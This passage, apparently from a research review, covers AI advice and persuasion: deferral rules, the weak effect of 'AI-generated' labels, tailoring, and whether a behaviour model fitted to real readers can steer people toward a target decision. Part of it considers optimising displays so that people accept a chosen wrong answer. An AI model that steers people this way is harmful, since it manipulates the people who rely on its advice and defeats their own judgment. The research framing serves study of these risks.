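Cohen and colleagues also calculated that accuracy on the visual puzzles would have been 69.5% if a program had accepted the AI's answer whenever one answer was clearly the most probable, and kept the person's answer otherwise. People who saw the probabilities and decided for themselves were right 60.5% of the time. The calculation used existing answers, so the rule needs testing on new people. The rule also stops people from deciding the clear cases, which may be unacceptable if the law or a hospital requires a person to make each decision.

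Labeling a message as AI-generated appears to do very little to change how persuasive it is. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages* (Hedrih, 2026) reports an experiment in which more than 1,500 Americans read messages about public policies. The messages moved opinion by almost 10 percentage points whether the label named an AI or a human expert as the author, even though most people believed the label. Labels don't help people judge the argument, so the disclosure rules discussed earlier would probably have to reveal more than the involvement of an AI to have much effect. Pauses timed to a person's trust, described earlier, look more promising.

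### What a fitted behaviour model adds

The experiments in this section used no fitted behaviour model, but their explanations still influenced people. A behaviour model is therefore useful only if it helps find displays that steer people better than the explanations a language model writes when simply asked to argue for an answer.

Shu and colleagues' experiment with hints about AI-written posts comes closest to a direct comparison. Hints optimised using records of real readers worked better than hints optimised using a language model in place of those readers. This is good evidence that data on real people can help. But the hints aimed at correct answers and came without a recommendation, so the experiment doesn't show how much a behaviour model would help someone who wants people to accept a particular wrong answer.

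Evidence from political persuasion suggests that the benefit of tailoring could be small. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle and colleagues (2025) compared a single generic message with messages tailored to the reader and with conversations. All three changed attitudes, but neither tailoring nor conversation worked much better than the generic message. But Rahman and colleagues found a large benefit from adapting an AI's arguments about shares to each person. Neither team tailored its messages with a behaviour model fitted to earlier decisions, so both comparisons are indirect.

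A simpler alternative to a behaviour model is to try a few styles and keep the best. In the experiment with driving routes, two styles persuaded people more than twice as often as two others. A designer could learn this from the average success rates alone. A behaviour model can improve on this approach when the best display varies from case to case or person to person. The program that selected GPT-4's comments relied on such variation.

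No experiment described here compares a behaviour model with generic persuasion on the same cases and target decisions. Such a test would need at least three groups. The first would see only the recommendation, the second would also see an explanation from a language model told only to argue for the target decision, and the third would see an explanation optimised for the same target with a behaviour model. To detect a difference between 60% and 65% of decisions matching the target, each group would need about 1,500 decisions, or 100 people with 15 cases each. Each group would need more decisions if people differed widely in how readily they accept advice.
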